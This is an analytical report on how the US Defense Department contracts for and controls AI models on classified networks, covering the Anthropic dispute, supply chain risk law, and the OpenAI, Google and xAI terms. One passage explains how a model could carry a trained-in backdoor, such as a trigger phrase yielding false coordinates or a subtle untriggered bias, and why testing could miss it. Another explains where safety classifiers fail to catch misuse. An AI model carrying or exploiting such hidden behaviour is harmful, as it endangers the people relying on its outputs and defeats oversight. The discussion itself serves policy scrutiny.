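Claude also kept working after the break. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove it and was still moving the last of its classified work to other models in September. Where access ended suddenly, government agencies ended it themselves. On the day of President Trump's order, GSA announced it was suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks.

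Drift, as Michael described it, cannot happen to a model whose weights are fixed, because new data doesn't alter them. He could have raised a milder problem, which is that the model's answers become less useful as its information goes out of date. If an enemy starts using a new radar after the model's training ends, the model will have no information about it unless someone supplies the documents. Supplying documents helps for a while, but eventually the department will want a newer model and will have to go back to the company for it.

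The evidence rules out a back door in Claude Gov in the sense of a way to reach the model remotely. A back door in the sense of behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model, such as giving false coordinates whenever a certain phrase appears, is harder to dismiss. Fixed weights do not protect against this, because the fault would already be there on delivery.

Testing might miss sabotage too. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a million tests that each try a different one would cover one in 125 million of them. But a saboteur would also need somebody to enter the phrase on a classified network at the right moment. A trigger common enough to appear in real work, such as the name of a country, is also more likely to appear in tests that imitate that work. A small bias with no trigger, such as slightly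 worse advice about one kind of weapon, might be the hardest to find, because testers could mistake it for an ordinary weakness.

Three months after Michael's memo, Anthropic limited what Fable 5 would do for users of a public service without telling them. Those limits seem to have depended on software that flagged requests, and Claude Gov has no safeguard that can act on a flag. But they still give the department a better reason than anything in the memo to demand a written list of the restrictions in each new model.

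The district court was not persuaded that Anthropic posed a special danger. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted vulnerability, and did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found anything malicious. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so any distrust of Claude over hidden behaviour should apply equally to the models that replaced it.

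### Influence through each new version

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, gave more weight to what happens when a model needs replacing. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reported that the judges pressed lawyers on the "black box" nature of Anthropic's technology at oral argument in May. In September the majority upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a broader law than the one the California court considered.

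The D.C. Circuit majority responded to the point about a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

This accurately describes how the department depends on its suppliers. AI models improve quickly, and a military that kept the same one for years would give up a great deal. With each replacement, the company can add a restriction or remove an ability, and it can also decline to supply a replacement. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the appeal, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk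 "even without an intent to sabotage".

However, the argument applies to every supplier. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX also decide how to train their next models, and the department cannot keep using the same versions indefinitely either. It has some protection against all of them, because it decides when to install a new version and can keep using the old one while it tests the new one. The district court relied on that control when it found that worries about future models were not urgent.

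The courts therefore disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to access or change a deployed model. The company instead influences what the next version will be like and whether the department gets it. The legal question was how much the department may do about that influence.

### OpenAI's design for classified networks

OpenAI planned to stay much more involved after delivery. In a statement on 28 February 2026, the day after it signed its agreement for classified networks, OpenAI described a design that depends on cloud hosting, its own safety software and staff with security clearances.

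Cloud hosting keeps the model off "edge devices" such as drones or vehicles. Users reach a central copy over a network, so OpenAI can put its safety software between them and the model. Some hosting arrangements may have been unsettled when the two sides signed. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI was not yet available on the Amazon cloud the government used.

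OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack and that it runs and updates the classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as acceptable and suspicious. The company expects the classifiers to help it "independently verify" that the department keeps to the agreed limits on use. It did not say whether they would block a suspicious request or only report it.

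OpenAI's cleared staff include safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", as well as the engineers placed with the military. OpenAI needs people with clearances because a report about a suspicious prompt on a classified network would probably be classified too. "In the loop" could mean reading such reports every day or advising on improvements a few times a year.

OpenAI also promised not to supply models without safety training, and said it could end the contract if the department broke its terms. It has not said whether the model would then stop working immediately or remain available during a transition, as Claude did.

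On paper, this gives OpenAI more continuing control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI can change its classifiers while officers are using the model. If the classifiers can block requests, a badly tuned update could stop legitimate work during an operation. This is close to what Michael feared from Anthropic. Yet the department accepted OpenAI's design on the same day that Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

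One explanation is that the department trusted OpenAI more. That would fit the government's argument in court, which eventually relied on its loss of trust in Anthropic. Another is that the agreement gives the department a say over updates to the safety software. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the contract might show which is right.

### The charge of "safety theater"

In an internal memo to Anthropic's staff, reportedly sent on 27 February, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were saying as "just straight up lies". The news site The Information published the memo in early March. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won the work Anthropic was losing, and the district court quoted the charge without any technical reasoning to support it.

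Safety classifiers will probably catch blatant misuse but miss misuse that resembles ordinary staff work, because the text they check often doesn't show what it is for. If an analyst asks a model to find patterns in 10,000 phone records, the request may look the same whether the phones belong to a foreign spy network or to Americans. A list of coordinates doesn't show whether a person will check it before a weapon fires. An engineer working alongside the analysts might know, but only if the analysts let the engineer see enough of the work.

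OpenAI published its defence before the memo leaked, so it was answering Anthropic's public arguments. It claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies.

The California court's later findings about Claude Gov's limited safeguards partly support this. But Claude Gov still had safety training, so the usage policy was not its only protection. OpenAI's design is stronger than Anthropic's if its classifiers work reasonably well, but OpenAI has not published any evidence of how well they work on military requests, and nobody outside the company and the Defense Department can check.

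OpenAI also argued that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on the device itself. That is true of weapons that must work without a connection. But a drone with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, so cloud hosting makes this use harder without preventing it. Preventing it depends on the contract, the safety software and the people monitoring how the model is used.

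### What is known about Google and xAI

Neither Google nor SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, has published a comparable account of its safeguards on classified networks. The papers The Intercept obtained don't provide one either, because they leave out both companies' contracts for those networks.

How much Google can see and change probably depends on where the model runs and who runs it. If the department runs Gemini in its own data centre through Google Distributed Cloud, Google would probably see and control about as little as Anthropic did. If Google's staff run the system, the company could have powers closer to OpenAI's. xAI's security-cleared engineers might see some of the work, but xAI has not described any safety software for classified use.

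### Who controls each step

The table compares the public version of Claude with the arrangements for classified work. "Not published" means neither the company nor the department has given a clear public account.

| Service | Who can see prompts | Who can block requests during use | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Claude | Anthropic's safety software checks them | Anthropic | Anthropic, which can also switch a request to another model | Anthropic |
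| Claude Gov | Not Anthropic; presumably the department or its contractors | Not Anthropic; its safeguard only records scores, though the model itself may refuse | Nobody can alter the deployed model remotely; Anthropic trains a replacement and the department approves it | The department; Anthropic can only withhold later versions |
| OpenAI on classified networks | OpenAI's safety software, and probably some cleared staff | Possibly OpenAI; whether its classifiers block or only report is not published | OpenAI trains new versions and updates the classifiers; the department's say is not published | The department can stop using it; OpenAI can end the contract over a breach, but whether it can switch the model off is not published |
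| Google on classified networks | Not published | Not published | Google trains new versions; the approval process is not published | Not published for Google; the department can stop using it |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) on classified networks | Not published | Not published | SpaceX trains new versions; the approval process is not published | Not published for SpaceX; the department can stop using it |

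## The terms of use, from company policies to any lawful use

Where a company can't see or block requests, the contract is its main way of limiting what the Defense Department does with a model. Between 2024 and 2026, the terms of these contracts changed from company-written lists of prohibited uses to a standard that permits any lawful use.

### Company policies before the 2025 awards

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use, according to The Intercept. After OpenAI dropped that ban, its policies still barred customers from using its products to develop or use weapons, so an army could use ChatGPT to help with payroll but not to design a missile.

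In June 2024, Anthropic instead kept its general usage policy and wrote exceptions into contracts with selected government agencies. These exceptions allowed the agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied to them.

Google had faced the question of military use the longest. In 2018 it was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Several employees resigned in protest and the company let the contract lapse, according to Fortune (2026). Google then promised not to supply AI for surveillance that violated international norms, or for technologies meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It withdrew that pledge in February 2025, five months before it received its $200 million award.

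### The terms in force in 2025

When OpenAI announced its award, it said that all uses "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". OpenAI revises those policies from time to time. Unless the agreement fixed a particular version, the company could have changed what the department was allowed to do by revising them.

Anthropic had a separate policy for the department, with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 this policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had loosened its restrictions on cyber operations considerably since 2024. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even when they were legal.

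The policy the court described bound the partners whose platforms delivered Claude to the department. Anthropic's own $200 million agreement presumably had similar limits, although the published extracts don't include them. Google and xAI have not published usage terms for their 2025 awards.

### The memo of 9 January 2026

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 made this demand a rule for all suppliers.

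In the memo, which sets out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The deadline was 180 days, or 8 July 2026. He argued that the department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

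This order covers contract terms, not the refusals a model learns in training. The same paragraph mentions training only to exclude models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. Refusing to help plan an air strike isn't untruthful, and the memo has no rule on refusals themselves.

Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all of the department's existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that do not come from an act of Congress. The memo lists test and evaluation as a possible "blocker". These powers matter because an "any lawful use" term leaves many of the limits on use to non-statutory rules.

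### What the new term changes

A company's usage policy prohibits the department from specific uses, while an "any lawful use" term allows every use that the law does not forbid. Under that term, the company can no longer prohibit legal uses it considers dangerous, and the department's lawyers usually become the first to judge whether a use is allowed.

The remaining limits vary in firmness depending on who can change them. The department can rewrite its own directives, but it cannot alter the Constitution or a statute. The president can amend an executive order, including Executive Order 12333, which governs much of American intelligence work.

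"Lawful" may not cover the department's directives. A directive is an internal instruction, and an officer who ignores one may be disobeying the department without breaking any law. If a contract requires only that use be lawful, the supplier might have no grounds to complain when the department uses a model in a way its own directive forbids.

Autonomous weapons are the clearest example of why the change from company policies to "any lawful use" matters. The law of war applies to every attack, whatever the weapon, but Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule specific to them is Directive 3000.09.

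### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has switched it on. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has chosen.

The directive does not ban either kind. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic testing against an enemy trying to defeat the system. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from the operator.

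Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. They review it again before it goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its software or intended targets change substantially.

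Some systems are exempt from these reviews. A drone that strikes only vehicles an operator has picked needs no senior approval, because it is semi-autonomous. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision is also exempt.

For language models, the directive's scope matters more than the reviews it requires. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve is probably not a weapon system by itself. The department might therefore never have to hold a senior review of the model, even if the officer always accepted its first suggestion after a few seconds' thought.

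The directive's policy section also doesn't specify how much human judgment is "appropriate" or when in an attack someone must exercise it. Warren asked Hegseth in July 2026 how the department decides this.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

On 28 February 2026, the day after signing its agreement for classified networks, OpenAI published what it called the relevant contract language. One test of each limit is whether deleting it would let the department do anything it could not already do.

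The department has general permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department sets its own operational requirements, and the published text does not name the protocols, so these conditions are unlikely to rule out many lawful uses.

The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not apply to it, so deleting the clause would permit almost nothing new. Directive 3000.09 refers to human judgment, not "human control", so the department could even argue that the directive never triggers the clause.

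The system may not take over other high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same ...". This restriction has the same structure, protecting human approval only where another rule already requires it.

**Testing.** AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through the rigorous testing that Directive 3000.09 requires. Here the contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023. If that date fixes the standard, the contract adds to the directive, because OpenAI could insist on the 2023 testing rules even after the department had relaxed them for everyone else.

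In intelligence work, any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and with two surveillance statutes, Executive Order 12333, and department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The department already had to comply with all of these rules.

The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". It would still allow monitoring under some constraint, however loose. Information that anyone can buy from a broker may also not count as private.

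The system may not support domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. That act, from 1878, already limits when the military can enforce civilian law.

Writing existing law into a contract still has some value. If the department broke a surveillance law with OpenAI's model, it would also breach the contract, and OpenAI could end the agreement. With only an "any lawful use" term, the company would have a weaker case for its right to leave. The clauses that mention department policy also deal with the uncertainty over whether "lawful" includes directives.

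But the clauses are narrower than the "red lines" that OpenAI published beside them. One red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", has no condition attached. In September OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement contained this restriction, again without the condition. Either the final contract is stricter than the published clause or Evans left out the qualification. OpenAI's public commitments on weapons already varied in February. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that Sam Altman had promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to existing Pentagon policy and falls short of Anthropic's limit.

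OpenAI also claims that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to them would not loosen its terms. The published clauses only partly support this. The testing clause gives a date for the directive, but the weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a court could read that as the policy in force when the department uses the model. The years in the surveillance laws' names, such as 1978, don't fix a version. A general clause elsewhere in the contract could settle the point, but OpenAI has not published one.

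### The March revision

Critics objected at once that the February wording left room for mass surveillance. Altman approached the department, and the two sides agreed on additions, which OpenAI published on 2 March. They had not formally signed the additions when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on them the next day, but Evans's September statement suggests that they later did.

Under the new text, the department shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. (In surveillance law, a US person is roughly a citizen or permanent resident.) A second sentence records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

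This is the one published limit that clearly seems to go beyond existing law. Government agencies buy personal data, and no general statute forbids it. If the department deleted this sentence, it could probably use OpenAI's models for analysis that the sentence rules out. The sentence is also stricter in one respect than Anthropic's prohibition on *mass* surveillance of Americans, because it covers the deliberate tracking of even one person.

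The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the ban. An analyst monitoring foreigners may also collect data on a great many Americans, which intelligence agencies call incidental collection, and the department could say it never meant to monitor them. The new text also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names some of those laws. OpenAI can read this as a reminder that the law supports the ban, but the department can read it as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids, in which case the revision would add very little. The specific mention of purchased data supports OpenAI's reading, since there would have been little reason to add it if the clause changed nothing.

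OpenAI announced a further restriction that does not appear in the quoted contract language. According to The Intercept (2026), Altman wrote that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "for example, the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI added that serving them would require a new agreement. The contract may state this exclusion in different wording, or the exclusion may rest only on the department's assurance. It is also unclear whether it covers the intelligence staffs of the combatant commands.

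### xAI's and Google's terms

xAI accepted the department's standard with no known exceptions. It signed an agreement for classified systems in February 2026, a few days before OpenAI, and agreed to "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A defense official confirmed the deal to Axios, but xAI did not comment, and the text is not public.

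At that point Google and OpenAI had accepted the standard only for unclassified work, where it made little practical difference. OpenAI told Axios that classified work "would require us to agree to a new or modified agreement" (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

Google followed in late April by amending its existing contract. Tom's Hardware reported that the amendment lets the department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". About 600 employees had signed a letter opposing such a deal, but this time the company went ahead.

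Google's limits are known only from a press report that Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify. According to that report, Google and the department agree that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally use "shall not" for a prohibition. "Should not" reads more like a shared expectation, and Google would find it hard to prove that the department had breached one.

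The qualification about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable under the text as long as an official supervised it. A Google spokesperson used the same ambiguous word order in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026). Google's text has one advantage over OpenAI's published clauses in that it explicitly includes target selection under autonomous weapons.

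Two other reported terms weaken Google's position. The agreement gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its own safety software. If both accounts are right, the department agreed to opposite arrangements for safety controls with two suppliers within about two months.

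Google can still limit its weapons work by choosing which projects to join. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from the $100 million drone swarm contest that SpaceX and xAI had entered. OpenAI's part in the same contest was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control and target selection. Such decisions don't depend on any contract with the department, but they also don't restrict how the department uses a general model it already has.

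### The agreements of May 2026

News reports of 1 May give different counts of the companies that signed agreements for classified networks. The department's morning announcement named seven, and Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's headline gives six because it counted Google separately. The final release from the Department of War names all eight.

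A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details, so "signed" is slightly too strong for the second group.

The release describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use". This could be slightly narrower than "any lawful use", since "operational" might exclude research or training, but it is more likely a press officer's rewording of the same standard. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, welcomed the phrase in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* as an acknowledgement of public anxiety about frontier AI, but the phrase commits the department only to obeying the law.

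None of the eight contracts was public when Warren asked for their full text in July. Warren also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any had received narrower language that the department never offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since 28 February. The answers would show whether the department had agreed to the surveillance clause only with OpenAI or with the other companies too. OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

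The list also includes suppliers for whom usage terms work differently. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computers that run other companies' models. Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that the group also included "open source" suppliers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the department can run its own copy, and the developer cannot cut off access if it objects to the use. This is an obvious attraction for the department, which has just argued with a supplier over limits on use.

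### One case under each set of terms

Purchased location data shows how the terms differ in practice. Phone apps collect records of where people go, and brokers sell them in bulk. Suppose that the department buys a year of such records for a million phones around a naval base in the United States. Most of the owners are Americans. An analyst could ask a model for either of these:

- **Profiles of everyone.** The model works out where each owner lives, works and travels, and lists those whose habits look unusual.
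- **One suspect's contacts.** The model finds the phones that repeatedly met the phone of a suspected foreign agent.

The law is partly unsettled on whether the department may buy Americans' personal data without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. An "any lawful use" term therefore leaves the department to interpret an open legal question in which it has an interest.

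The table applies the known terms to both requests. It assumes that the department's lawyers have approved the purchase and the analysis.

| Terms | Profiles of everyone | One suspect's contacts | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the department | Not allowed | Probably allowed, as foreign intelligence analysis | "Mass surveillance of Americans" |
| xAI, February 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | "All lawful use" |
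| OpenAI, 28 February 2026 | Probably allowed, given a foreign intelligence purpose and some limits on the search | Probably allowed | "Unconstrained" and "private information" |
| OpenAI, 2 March 2026 | Not allowed, on the natural reading | Unclear if the contacts are American | "Deliberate tracking" and "commercially acquired" |
| Google, as reported | Probably allowed if an official oversees it | Probably allowed | "Should not" and "appropriate human oversight" |
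| Other May 2026 agreements | Not published | Not published | "Lawful operational use", from the press release |

The hardest entry to judge is the search for a suspect's contacts under OpenAI's March terms. Looking for a foreign agent's network is ordinary counterintelligence, but once the model returns a list of ten Americans and the analyst asks where each of them went next, the analyst is deliberately tracking them. OpenAI's clause seems to forbid that second question, while Anthropic's policy probably would have allowed it, because tracking ten people is not mass surveillance.

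OpenAI's February terms would have allowed the use its critics feared most if the department described the purpose suitably. The revision two days later closed most of this loophole.

### Changes since the May agreements

President Trump extended the policy across the national security agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to Hegseth and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, among others. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, told clients that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The Council on Foreign Relations describes these companies more narrowly, as ones that "repeatedly limit" government use.

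The difference could matter to OpenAI, whose March clause itself limits government use. The narrower description would probably not apply to a company that negotiated one restriction and then kept to its contract. Under the broader one, the clause remains in place mainly because the department chose to accept it, and a future negotiator might reject it.

The privacy group EPIC objected to the memorandum for another reason, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Under an "any lawful use" term, those laws are most of the limits that remain, so EPIC's objection is that the rules the new contracts rely on are weak.

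Civilian agencies may get similar terms. In the spring, the General Services Administration drafted a contract clause that would give the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose during the contract, according to Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog. Such a licence would make it harder for a company to withdraw its model over a disputed use, which is the remedy OpenAI says it has against the Defense Department.

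Directive 3000.09 may change too. Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update it, "potentially radically", soon after NSPM-11. A month later, Warren still quoted the 2023 text and asked whether the department planned to modify it.

Demand for autonomous weapons has meanwhile grown. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo. If the department loosens the directive before that command starts work, suppliers whose contracts allow "any lawful use" without further limits will have no contractual grounds to object. OpenAI could object to weaker testing requirements because its contract names the 2023 version of the directive. To object to weaker requirements for human control, it would have to persuade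 the department or a court that "Department policy" means the policy of February 2026.

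## The dispute over Anthropic's two limits

In talks with the Defense Department, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department ended its business with Anthropic over these two limits. It also declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, although it could have just bought its AI elsewhere. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results about those declarations.

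### The talks over GenAI.mil

The talks began in autumn 2025 with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department immediately demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed each other draft contract terms. This account of the talks comes mostly from the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, were unlikely to come up on GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified office work. They mattered more on classified networks, where they already applied to the department's use of Claude Gov.

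In the emails, Amodei based his argument mainly on how Claude behaves. Anthropic had concluded from training and testing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that AI enabled kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address". On 15 January Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess how the department conducted operations.

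Amodei's public case was more political. In an essay that month, he called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better models could one day remove the objection about reliability, but they would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance by making it more effective.

According to Lin's ruling, the department's argument was about who should decide how the military could use Claude. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute later expanded on this, writing that "operational uncertainty" arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders do need to know that a tool they plan around will be available. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if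 it wanted to.

### The claim that officers would have to call Anthropic

Michael wrote in his 2 March memo justifying the designation that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained the charge in a court declaration three weeks later. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the two limits.

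Lin read this as an offer to loosen the limits. Without an exception, the contract would have forbidden the use, so a procedure for granting exceptions gave the department more freedom. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

Lin's reading of the contract is right, but Michael's complaint makes sense from a commander's point of view. Suppose a base faces a swarm of attack drones, and its commander has seconds to act and wants Claude to direct the defensive fire without waiting for an operator. An exception that depends on reaching a company executive is nearly worthless in that situation. Still, the call would only have settled whether the use was allowed. Anthropic could not see or block the request, so an officer who skipped the call would have broken the contract, but Claude would have kept working.

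### The questioned operation

Michael's other reason for distrusting Anthropic was that an unnamed executive at the company had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, in a remark to one of the department's software contractors. Michael wrote that the remark "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic filed press reports with the court which said that it had told Palantir it was worried about Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei also told the department, before it took any action, that the company did not object to that use of its tools.

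The two courts interpreted this episode differently. The D.C. Circuit described it as a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use, which left the department unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Lin pointed out that the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's legality or morality, and that Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Michael's own memo weakens the idea of a contract dispute, because he wrote that the use was "clearly permitted" by the existing terms.

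The remark is weak evidence of a plan to interfere, though a customer might reasonably worry after hearing it, especially during an operation. The department could have asked Anthropic for a written assurance. The reports are also in some tension with Amodei's public statement on 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

### The ultimatum and the orders

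Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to obtain Claude without the limits. Because the first threat implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it, the threats make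 more sense as bargaining pressure than as an assessment of risk.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

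In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have forced Amazon, which supplies the department, to stop selling Claude to its civilian cloud customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but refused to agree to a court order blocking it.

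The formal reasons came after Friday, 27 February. Michael dated his memo Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received the notice on Wednesday, 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin's ruling describes no later exchange of drafts.

The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. (Lin's ruling dates this order to 5 March, the D.C. Circuit's to 6 March.)

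More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, together they would cost it at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the department, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

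### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after concerns in 2010 that a global computer industry had left the department open to attacks hidden in the equipment it bought. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is section 4713 of title 41 and lets the head of an agency bar contracts with a supplier, as well as subcontracts that would use the supplier for the agency's work.

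The definitions of "supply chain risk" in the two laws follow the same pattern. Someone may do something to a product at some stage of its life, with a harmful effect on how it works. The wording differs in these places:

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Named acts | "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" | The same two, and "extract data" |
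| General act at the end of the list | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages | From design to maintenance | From design to maintenance, and also disposition and retirement |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the information on it |
| Named effects | "surveil, deny, disrupt" | The same three |
| General effect at the end of the list | "otherwise degrade" | "otherwise manipulate" |

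Section 3252 requires the department to show a risk that an adversary will undermine a system, but section 4713 doesn't require the person to be an adversary. Section 4713 also uses the verb "manipulate," which can mean hostile tampering or simply controlling how something works. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is controlling how the model works, so whether Anthropic fits section 4713's newer definition depends largely on which meaning applies.

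Both laws also require a written finding that the action is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 4713 adds a right for the supplier to receive notice and respond before the agency acts, but the agency head may postpone this for an urgent national security interest.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the section 3252 designation was unlawful in both substance and procedure.

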